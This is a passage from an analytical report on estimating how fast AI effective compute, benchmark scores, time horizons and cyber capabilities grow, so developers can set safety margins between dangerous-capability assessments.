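Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the way the model represents word order, and the normalisation that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

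The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7x for a modern transformer over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before transformers, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Including estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens) brought the total to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

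Most of the missing gain, they argue, appears only at larger scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a series of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − L₀ = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, L₀ is the part of it that no model can remove, C is training compute, and α determines how fast the loss falls as compute rises. If two methods have the same α, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the better method has a larger α, its advantage keeps growing as compute rises. The fitted values of α were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows roughly as compute to the power 0.39, which follows from setting the two curves equal and dividing 0.093 by 0.067 to get about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

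A transformer with its post-2017 components removed had an α of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that these later refinements give about the same efficiency gain at any size, while the move from LSTMs to transformers gives more as models grow. They also calculated the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 recipe in which developers increase data and model size equally. An earlier recipe favoured larger models over more data, and it becomes less efficient by comparison as scale increases.

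Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP), the efficiency gain is 352x from the switch to transformers, 3.7x from the better split between data and model size, and 2.6x from the remaining refinements. Together, these multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first two gains depend on training scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

This total is extrapolated from experiments that used roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Changing the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Over eleven years, that is 1.8x to 2.6x a year, a fairly narrow range for an allowance that covers six months. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the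 gap. The experiments also exclude reinforcement learning and innovations after 2023.

The 2024 regression, by contrast, found little sign that gains from better algorithms depend on scale. When Ho's team let the scaling exponents in their equation improve over time, the effect was negligible. A version in which all progress came through the exponents predicted held-out results about as badly as versions with no algorithmic progress. However, a regression on historical models has trouble detecting scale-dependence because the newest methods were usually used with the largest training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two directly, but only in tiny models. Ho and colleagues (2025) assumed that gains do not depend on scale and wrote that they lacked the data to test this assumption. The experiments are better evidence than the regression on whether scale-dependent gains exist,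 but nobody has measured how large those gains are at the scale of a 2026 model.

### When the two rates can be multiplied

The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency can simply be multiplied if efficiency gains don't depend on scale. If they do, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from growing compute, and the product applies only to a developer whose compute grows at the historical pace.

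In an extreme case, efficiency rises 3x a year while compute rises 5x, and all of the efficiency gain comes from the larger scale. A developer that only doubles its compute in a year would then gain 1.6x in efficiency, because 3 raised to the power ln 2/ln 5 is about 1.6. Its effective compute would grow 3.2x, rather than the 6x obtained by multiplying 2x by 3x. A developer that raises its compute tenfold would gain 4.8x in efficiency, for a total of 48x instead of 30x. Simple multiplication therefore overestimates growth for a developer that is slowing down and underestimates it for one that is scaling unusually fast.

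Measured efficiency growth also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency appears to rise about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but a developer setting an allowance wants to know how far its next model will be ahead of the last one it assessed, which was almost certainly already a transformer. A historical rate measured from an LSTM includes an advantage that both models share.

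Small experiments can also understate how much a new method saves. A company might test each new method on small models and add up the savings. A method with a better α would show modest savings in those tests but save much more in the full run. The company can reduce this risk by training models of several sizes with both the old and new recipes and comparing the slopes of the two curves.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that improvements usually arrive as separate innovations rather than as a smooth halving of cost. An average of 3x a year could consist of several half-years with little improvement followed by a gain like the tenfold one from reasoning techniques. The gain in a particular six months may therefore differ greatly from the figure implied by the yearly rate.

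### From multiples to months

With those reservations, if compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x (close to the 2024 regression), effective compute grows 15x a year, or 3.9x (the square root of 15) over six months. With Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6x for efficiency, it grows 30x a year, or 5.5x over six months. Effective compute takes 12 × ln(m)/ln(G) months to grow by a factor of m, where G is its yearly growth factor.

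| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth in six months | Months until 4x | Months until 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (lowest, Ho and colleagues) | 5x | 2.2x | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| 2.1x (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10.5x | 3.2x | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 3x (near the 2024 regression) | 15x | 3.9x | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 6x (central, Ho and colleagues) | 30x | 5.5x | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 9x (best recipes, Ho and colleagues) | 45x | 6.7x | 4.4 | 5.6 |
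| 50x (highest, Ho and colleagues) | 250x | 15.8x | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Anthropic's original three-month limit would normally have required a test well before its 4x limit did, since effective compute grows only 2.0x in three months at 15x a year and 2.3x at 30x. After Anthropic extended the calendar limit to six months, the two limits almost coincided at 15x a year, but at 30x a model would reach the 4x limit over a month before the calendar required a test. In the worst case under Anthropic's first policy, 1.5x of growth remained. Effective compute would take 1.8 months to grow that much at 15x a year and 1.4 months at 30x, which is enough time for the company's one-month target for a full assessment, with a few weeks left to respond.

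Nearly all the uncertainty in six-month growth comes from efficiency. If efficiency grows 3x a year, raising compute growth from 4x to 6x a year raises six-month growth only from 3.5x to 4.2x. If compute grows 5x a year, raising efficiency growth from 1x to 50x a year raises six-month growth from 2.2x to 15.8x. A developer knows its own training plans, so it can replace the industry's 5x with the increase it intends, but it has no comparable way to find out how much its methods will improve.

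Growth in effective compute can also be estimated without splitting it into two parts. Ho and colleagues found that the capability frontier rose 0.55 units a year on their scale. Dividing this by k and exponentiating gives e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26x a year, close to the 30x from multiplying the two rates. The estimate ranges from 16x with the highest k of the three LLaMA families to 98x with the lowest. Over six months, that is growth of about 4x to 10x, a narrower range than the one in the table, although it leaves out the statistical error in the 0.55.

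Most of this remaining spread comes from k, which cancels if the developer converts the result back into points on the same scale. A low k means that effective compute has grown by a larger multiple, but also that each multiple adds less capability. If the developer takes its growth rate from one study and its conversion into capability from another, k no longer cancels. The developer could then combine a high growth rate with a high estimate of the capability each multiple adds and set an allowance several times too large, or combine two low estimates and set one far too small.

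## Scaling studies that convert effective compute into test scores

A developer that expects effective compute to grow fourfold before its next assessment still has to estimate how that will change its models' test scores. A fourfold increase makes almost no difference on some tests, but on others it can take a model from failing half the time to failing rarely. Researchers estimate the effect by testing models trained with different amounts of compute and fitting curves to the results.

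### From compute to loss to score

The traditional method has two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as modelling loss from compute and then modelling the benchmark score from loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for the first step. With the symbols changed, it is:

L = L₀ + a/N^x + b/D^y

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Training compute, C, is proportional to N × D, so a developer that divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way gets a power law:

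L − L₀ ∝ C^(−xy/(x + y))

Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, which means that a fourfold increase in compute cuts the removable loss by about 12%. No developer defines a capability threshold in terms of loss, so this figure is of little use until the loss is converted into test scores.

That step usually produces an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%. Many researchers skip the loss and fit the curve to compute directly:

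score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u + v ln C)))

Here u sets where the curve rises and v sets how steeply. The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying effective compute by a given factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the starting level of compute. Suppose a 4x increase in effective compute triples the odds of success on some test.

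| Score before | Score after 4x | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| 20% | 42.9% | 22.9 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 |

A 4x increase in effective compute raises the score of a model at 5% by 8.6 points, about a third of the gain for a model at 50%. On a 20-task test, the weaker model would go from one success to two or three, which a tester could easily attribute to luck. But two more 4x increases would bring it to about 59%. A developer that saw the 8.6-point gain and allowed for the same gain over the next interval would therefore allow far too little. It would do better to set the allowance in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which rise by the same amount with each 4x increase.

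The steepness of the curve also determines what score should trigger an alert. In 2023, Anthropic treated a 50% success rate on a list of tasks as a sign of autonomous replication, and set an alert 6x lower in effective compute. If 4x more effective compute triples the odds of success, a model 6x below the threshold would score about 19%. If 4x more multiplies the odds by nine, the model would score between 5% and 6%. A tester who has only seen models score near zero has very little data to tell the two curves apart.

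### How well the curves have predicted scores

In 2024 Owen tested how predictable benchmark scores are by fitting curves to public models from different families. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, reports that the errors reached 20 percentage points when he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute. That figure is for BIG-Bench and MMLU, which are broad collections of tasks; Owen found individual tasks harder to predict. On the illustrative curve above, a tenfold increase raises a model's score from 50% to 86%, so an error of 20 points would be more than half of the expected gain.

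Model families differ in how much capability they get from the same training compute. To work around this, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict scores on hard tests from scores on easy ones. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models in 21 families and used principal component analysis, a method that condenses many correlated scores into a few. Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone nearly 80%. Within each family, this first score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

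Ruan and colleagues then used 47 weaker models to fit S-curves that predict scores on harder tasks from the combined scores, and checked the predictions against 30 stronger models. These predictions were much more accurate than those based on raw training compute. They published the curves in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the curves predicted well. On multi-step agent tasks, they predicted GPT-4's score from weaker models, though on one of the two agent benchmarks GPT-4 was the only model they held back for testing.

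To make their results readable, Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's capability as the number of operations a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, which is effective compute with Llama 2 as the older method. Their approach is limited for setting a growth allowance because it requires a model's scores on easy benchmarks to predict its scores on hard ones. When a developer sets an allowance, the model does not exist yet, so the developer has to forecast the easy scores first, and any error carries over into the hard ones.

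In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model can score after fine-tuning, given its pre-training compute, which is closer to the developer's question. They fitted S-curves to the score that 98% of models stay below, using about 5,000 existing results and about 2,400 models they evaluated themselves. For the main test, they fitted the curve on models from one period and checked it on models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

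This result offers limited reassurance, because if 96% of new models fall below the curve, 4% exceed it. That is twice the intended share, and those are the models that could overshoot a threshold. The test also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had reached, and a frontier developer's next model may well use more.

Hard mathematics was the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test weighted towards knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers can train a model of fixed size on more text, so extra compute may explain some of the rise. Even so, a curve fitted to the early mathematics results would have predicted later models' scores badly.

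### When the predictions fail

Averages over many tasks hide irregular results on individual tasks. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Gadre and colleagues predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to the same study and looked at 46 tasks one at a time. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

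Small changes in set-up could change the pattern of scores. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. One group found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the models it tested covered too narrow a range of loss. A developer comparing its last three or four models could run into the same problem.

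A dangerous-capability test is more like one of the 46 tasks than like the average of 17, so the warning from the 39% figure is more relevant than Gadre's small prediction error. But the 39% comes from small research models and ordinary benchmarks, and the share among dangerous-capability tests could be higher or lower.

Some of the irregularity may come from poor experiments. Lourie and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could see no scaling law in the loss. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were far more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Better tuning therefore makes the first step of the conversion more reliable, although they warn that extrapolating the loss still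 compounds small errors.

The second step depends on the training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they were pre-trained on the same data. Frontier developers change their data between models, so two models with equal loss may perform differently on a dangerous task. For instance, a company that adds a large collection of biology papers could raise its model's biology scores by more than one would expect from the change in overall loss.

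More flexible methods reduce the average error. On 66 tasks, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56 percentage points for ordinary S-curves and 1.99 for a neural network trained on the past scores of many models. On the illustrative curve, a 3.56-point error corresponds to a factor of about 2.1 in effective compute for a model scoring 5%, but only about 1.2 for a model scoring 50%. The first factor is more than the 1.5x left in the worst case under Anthropic's first policy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tested the earlier forecasting methods on difficult reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are probably closer to the tasks that concern a safety team.

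### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The worst case for an allowance is an ability that appears without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Most of the apparent cases they found in BIG-Bench came from tests that gave credit only for choosing the right option or matching the whole answer exactly. Suppose a model must get all ten parts of an answer right. If its chance of getting each part right rises from 60% to 80% to 90% to 95%, and errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.6% to 11% to 35% to 60%. The model improves steadily at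 the parts, but its exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme version, in which an underlying score rises with the logarithm of scale but the test reports only whether that score has passed a cutoff, so the reported result goes from 0 to 1 in a single step.

Having too few models can also make a steep but smooth curve look like a sudden jump, as when five models are spread over several orders of magnitude of compute. Ruan and colleagues used many more models on four tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent. They found smooth S-curves and could often forecast the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance.

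Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two broad knowledge tests, and found that this probability still began to rise sharply once loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task with numbers of unfamiliar length, their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure of error, so two training runs with identical compute could end up at different levels of ability. If frontier models behave this way, which small experiments cannot establish, a compute forecast can at best give the probability that the next model has a given ability.

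For dangerous tasks, the reply to Wei's team solves only part of the problem. An attack on a computer network either works or doesn't, and a synthesis with one failed step may produce nothing, so the pass-or-fail score is often the one that matters. Shah and colleagues concede this and add that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

A developer can still score the steps of a dangerous task separately from the start. In the ten-part example, a step score of 80% is a useful warning when the model completes the whole task only 11% of the time. Multiplying the step scores doesn't reliably predict the score on the whole task, because a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the product, and a model that always fails at one crucial step will do worse.

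### Google DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on *approximate continuity*. Shah and colleagues define this as general capabilities rising fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption allows for infrequent, moderate surprises confined to a narrow skill. They also say that the safety margin allowed for growth must be wider when improvements are less predictable.

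Shah and colleagues argue partly from the history of other technologies. When thousands of people work on improving something, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves other parts as bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues searched the historical record and found several leaps worth more than a century of earlier progress, but concluded that such leaps were rare. In the literature on emergence in AI, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90% on a task. Their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, each involved roughly a tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

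A developer that tested at every 4x increase in compute would have had at least one test between the two ends of each jump. This is good evidence for testing at fixed multiples of compute, but weaker evidence for testing only at release, since successive releases could be 10x or more apart. It also provides little evidence about changes that raw compute does not capture. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many academic studies of emergence hold the supporting software constant while varying scale, and that the jumps might look larger if the studies included improvements in software or post-training.

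Even if test scores rise smoothly with effective compute, they can rise very quickly over time. If effective compute grows 15x a year, it takes about six months to grow 4x. If the growth rate doubles on a logarithmic scale, to 225x a year, the same 4x takes about three months. Each 4x raises the score by the same amount in both cases, but a developer that tests every six months would now see effective compute grow about 16x between tests.

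Shah and colleagues think growth of this kind is plausible if AI systems take over AI research. They use a standard economic model in which

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better, and λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, I rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ − β). Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β. Erdil and colleagues estimate λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model overstates the chance of acceleration by leaving out the compute that experiments need, and understates it by leaving out growth in the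 stock of chips.

An interval set in effective compute would shorten automatically during such an acceleration, which is a strong reason to keep one alongside a calendar limit. But the tests would not become faster, so if a full assessment still took a month, the developer might have to stop training while it ran.

### From general scores to dangerous ones

Most scaling studies use general benchmarks, and a developer needs to know whether dangerous capabilities follow them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, calculated a general capability score from 14 benchmarks for 24 base models, which had only been through pre-training, and 22 chat models. They then measured how closely the ranking of models on various safety tests matched their ranking on the general score. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. (For tests on which a higher score means more danger, they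 report the correlations with a minus sign, which the table leaves out.)

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Exploiting software flaws | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The three knowledge tests come from the WMDP benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Models with more general knowledge also tend to know more about these subjects. The link was much weaker for the exploit test, in which a model has to apply its knowledge. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation can mean that a test measures a different ability, or that it has too little data to detect small changes. Models from 2024 and earlier may have been too weak at exploitation for the test to show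 differences between them.

High correlations show that the models rank in a similar order on both measures, but not how quickly hazardous-knowledge scores rise as general capability grows. The models covered roughly a thousandfold range of training compute, and over that range even a loose relationship gives a high correlation, so two models only 4x apart in compute could still often rank in the wrong order. A developer can use general scores as a rough guide to hazardous knowledge if it fits a separate curve for each test, but this study gives it little reason to use them as a guide to practical cyberattack ability.

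### Compute spent after training

All these curves give each trained model a single score, but the score also depends on *test-time compute*, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. One way to use more of it is to make repeated attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts, which is useful to an attacker who can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing. The other way is to let the model work for longer on a single attempt, so that it can try different approaches and correct its mistakes.

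The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the effect of letting its test agents use more tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, the frontier time horizon on narrow cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so raising the token budget twentyfold produced the same gain as 13 months of progress at that rate, without further training.

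Small budgets cut off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly with the time it takes a skilled person. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A failure at a smaller budget would have looked like a lack of ability. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in programming and cyberattacks.

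Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a developer correcting for larger token budgets would need to adjust its growth rate as well as its horizon estimates. For models released over roughly the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying this increase to the earlier estimate would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9 and raise growth over six months from 2.4x to 4.1x. This calculation is rough because AISI fitted the 4.7-month trend to a longer period.

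Developers' definitions of effective compute exclude this spending. Two assessments with the same small token budget can therefore understate both how capable a model is and how fast capability is growing. Testing at the largest budget a serious attacker could afford would reduce both errors, but that budget will grow as tokens become cheaper, even after a model's training has finished. The developer has to allow for that growth separately in the safety buffer.

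## Benchmark scores tracked over time

A developer can plot past benchmark scores against release dates, fit a line, and extend the line to the date of the next assessment. This skips the conversions from months to effective compute and from effective compute to test scores, so it needs no estimate of anyone's training compute. The line also includes gains from post-training that compute estimates miss. But the developer has to assume that whatever drove past growth will continue at the same pace, and the line can't show what would happen if the developer's next model used ten times the compute of the last one instead of three.

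Percentage scores extrapolate poorly because they flatten out as they near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon avoid this in different ways.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI uses the approach that Ho and colleagues developed for their capability scale. Each model has a single capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows:

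score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fitting procedure adjusts every capability, difficulty and steepness together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they took none of the same tests, provided models in between took both old and new tests. The index can therefore keep rising after a benchmark saturates (the best models score too high for it to separate them), as long as harder benchmarks are available by then.

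Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. If a model's index value rises 7 points from 150, its score on that benchmark rises from 50% to 67%. The same rise from 130 lifts the score from 12% to 21%. With a steepness of 0.3, the model that started at 150 would go from 50% to 89%. A developer could fit a difficulty and a steepness to one of its own dangerous-capability tests, then convert expected growth in the index into an expected score on that test.

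Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best Epoch Capabilities Index score sped up by about 90% after April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to about 15. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At 14 to 15 points a year, the best score rises 7 to 7.5 points in six months.

A developer that ignored the break would set too small an allowance. A single line fitted to scores from equal periods before and after April 2024 would rise about 11.5 points a year, or 5.8 points in six months. At the recent rate, models would gain that much in under five months.

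An overall score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On separate indexes, Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of growth at the frontier. If a capability threshold concerned a skill in which a model was 6 points ahead of its overall score, that lead would use up almost all of an allowance for six months' growth in the overall index.

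### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates time horizons on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. With the curve in terms of the logarithm of human time, it can be written as:

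chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), which is a quarter of h when b is 1. If b stays the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same rate, and METR finds very similar trends for the two.

A model can be much more reliable on some tasks at its 50% horizon than on others of similar length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be fully reliable at a particular dangerous task that is longer than its horizon.

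The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons against release date. The slope gives the doubling time in days, d, and horizons grow by a factor of 2^(182.5/d) over six months.

### The choice of data window

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and reported doubling times for three windows of data. The growth factors in this table follow from those doubling times.

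| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Growth in six months | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9x | 197 days | 1.9x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 2.2x | 131 days | 2.6x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 3.2x | 89 days | 4.2x |

On the revised tasks, expected growth over six months is 1.9x based on the trend since 2019 and 4.2x based on the trend since 2024. Suppose a developer sets its capability threshold at a 40-hour horizon and assesses its models every six months. To allow for growth between assessments, it would set its alert threshold at 21 hours using the first trend or 9.6 hours using the second. A model with a 15-hour horizon would trigger the alert only at the lower threshold.

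A long window contains more models, so one unusual release has less influence. By January, METR had placed only 11 state-of-the-art models on the revised tasks, and even fewer of those came out after the start of 2024. But methods have changed, which favors a short window. The 197-day figure includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are weak evidence of how fast reasoning models improve. The ECI also speeds up in 2024, and it uses different tests, though it covers many of the same models. A developer that chooses the long window therefore needs some reason to expect growth to return to its earlier pace.

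A short window can also exaggerate the growth rate if it starts just before a large one-off gain, because the fitted line projects that gain forward as if it would recur every few months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, or 2.7x in six months, starting with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, AISI used the 80% horizon, and in March 2026 METR corrected a fitting error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The difference between 2.7x and 4.2x therefore can't be attributed to the starting date alone.

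The ECI implies a similar growth rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR measured. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.0 to 4.3 months and grows 2.6x to 2.8x in six months. This is weak confirmation because the rule of thumb comes from the same horizon measurements.

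METR fits an exponential trend because it matched the data much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one (a hyperbolic curve gets steeper even on a logarithmic chart). But METR made that comparison with models released up to March 2025. If the growth rate has been rising since then, the exponential trend will underestimate the next few models.

### A series for cyberattack skills

AISI's cyber series comes closer to measuring a dangerous capability than the ECI or METR's main series, neither of which measures one directly. In AISI's tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts made timed attempts at over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the others would take. AISI reports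 the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. This raised expected growth over six months from 1.7x to 2.4x. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both models were well above the two trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

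Suppose a developer had set its capability threshold at a 10-hour cyber horizon and used the November figure to set its alert threshold, which would have been about 6 hours. A model at 5 hours would not have triggered an alert, but at the February rate its successor would have reached about 12 hours six months later. It would have exceeded the capability threshold even without a jump like the one AISI found in the spring.

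The February estimate did not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 2.3x to 2.8x over six months. But this check cannot show whether the trend will change, and the next two models AISI tested were well above the February trend.

AISI also runs two *cyber ranges*, simulated attacks on small company networks in which the model starts with network access and faces no defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete the other, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. The version AISI had tested earlier had not completed Cooling Tower. A developer that reassesses only when a model has a new name would miss a gain like this.

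The tasks in the cyber series cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI says its results do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold or how well models would do against defended systems. A developer can use the series to estimate how fast capability is growing, but has to run its own tests to find how far its models are from its threshold.

### When models reach the top of the test

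A tester can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. When it passes nearly everything, there are too few failures to fix the upper end of the S-curve, and the horizon could be almost any large number. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes this happening to Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's central estimate was 12 hours, twice that of the model that had led two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

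Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. In the example with a 40-hour threshold, the alert based on growth since 2019 would be at 21 hours, which is too high for these tasks to measure reliably. The alert at 9.6 hours is still measurable. A developer should check that its tests are reliable at the alert threshold before using it. A fast growth rate makes this easier because it lowers the alert threshold.

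AISI had the same problem with shorter tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

A saturated test tends to make growth look too slow. If a developer measures one model at 12 hours and records its successor as "at least 16", treating 16 as the result gives growth of 1.3x. The real figure could be 4x, in which case the next allowance would be far too small. The calculation should treat 16 as a lower bound.

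Testers can keep a series of scores going as models approach a benchmark's limit, but every method has drawbacks. AISI's small token budget keeps scores low enough to compare models, but it understates what they can do and, as AISI's later work on token budgets found, how fast they improve. A tester can instead report the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, which is shorter than the 50% horizon and so reaches the limit later. Naam puts Mythos Preview at about 4 hours on METR's 80% measure. The 80% horizon is less useful if an attacker can retry freely, since a model that succeeds half the time may be dangerous enough.

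Adding harder tasks to a benchmark changes its scale. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number of tasks lasting 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Together, changes like these made the trend in time horizons since 2023 about a fifth steeper.

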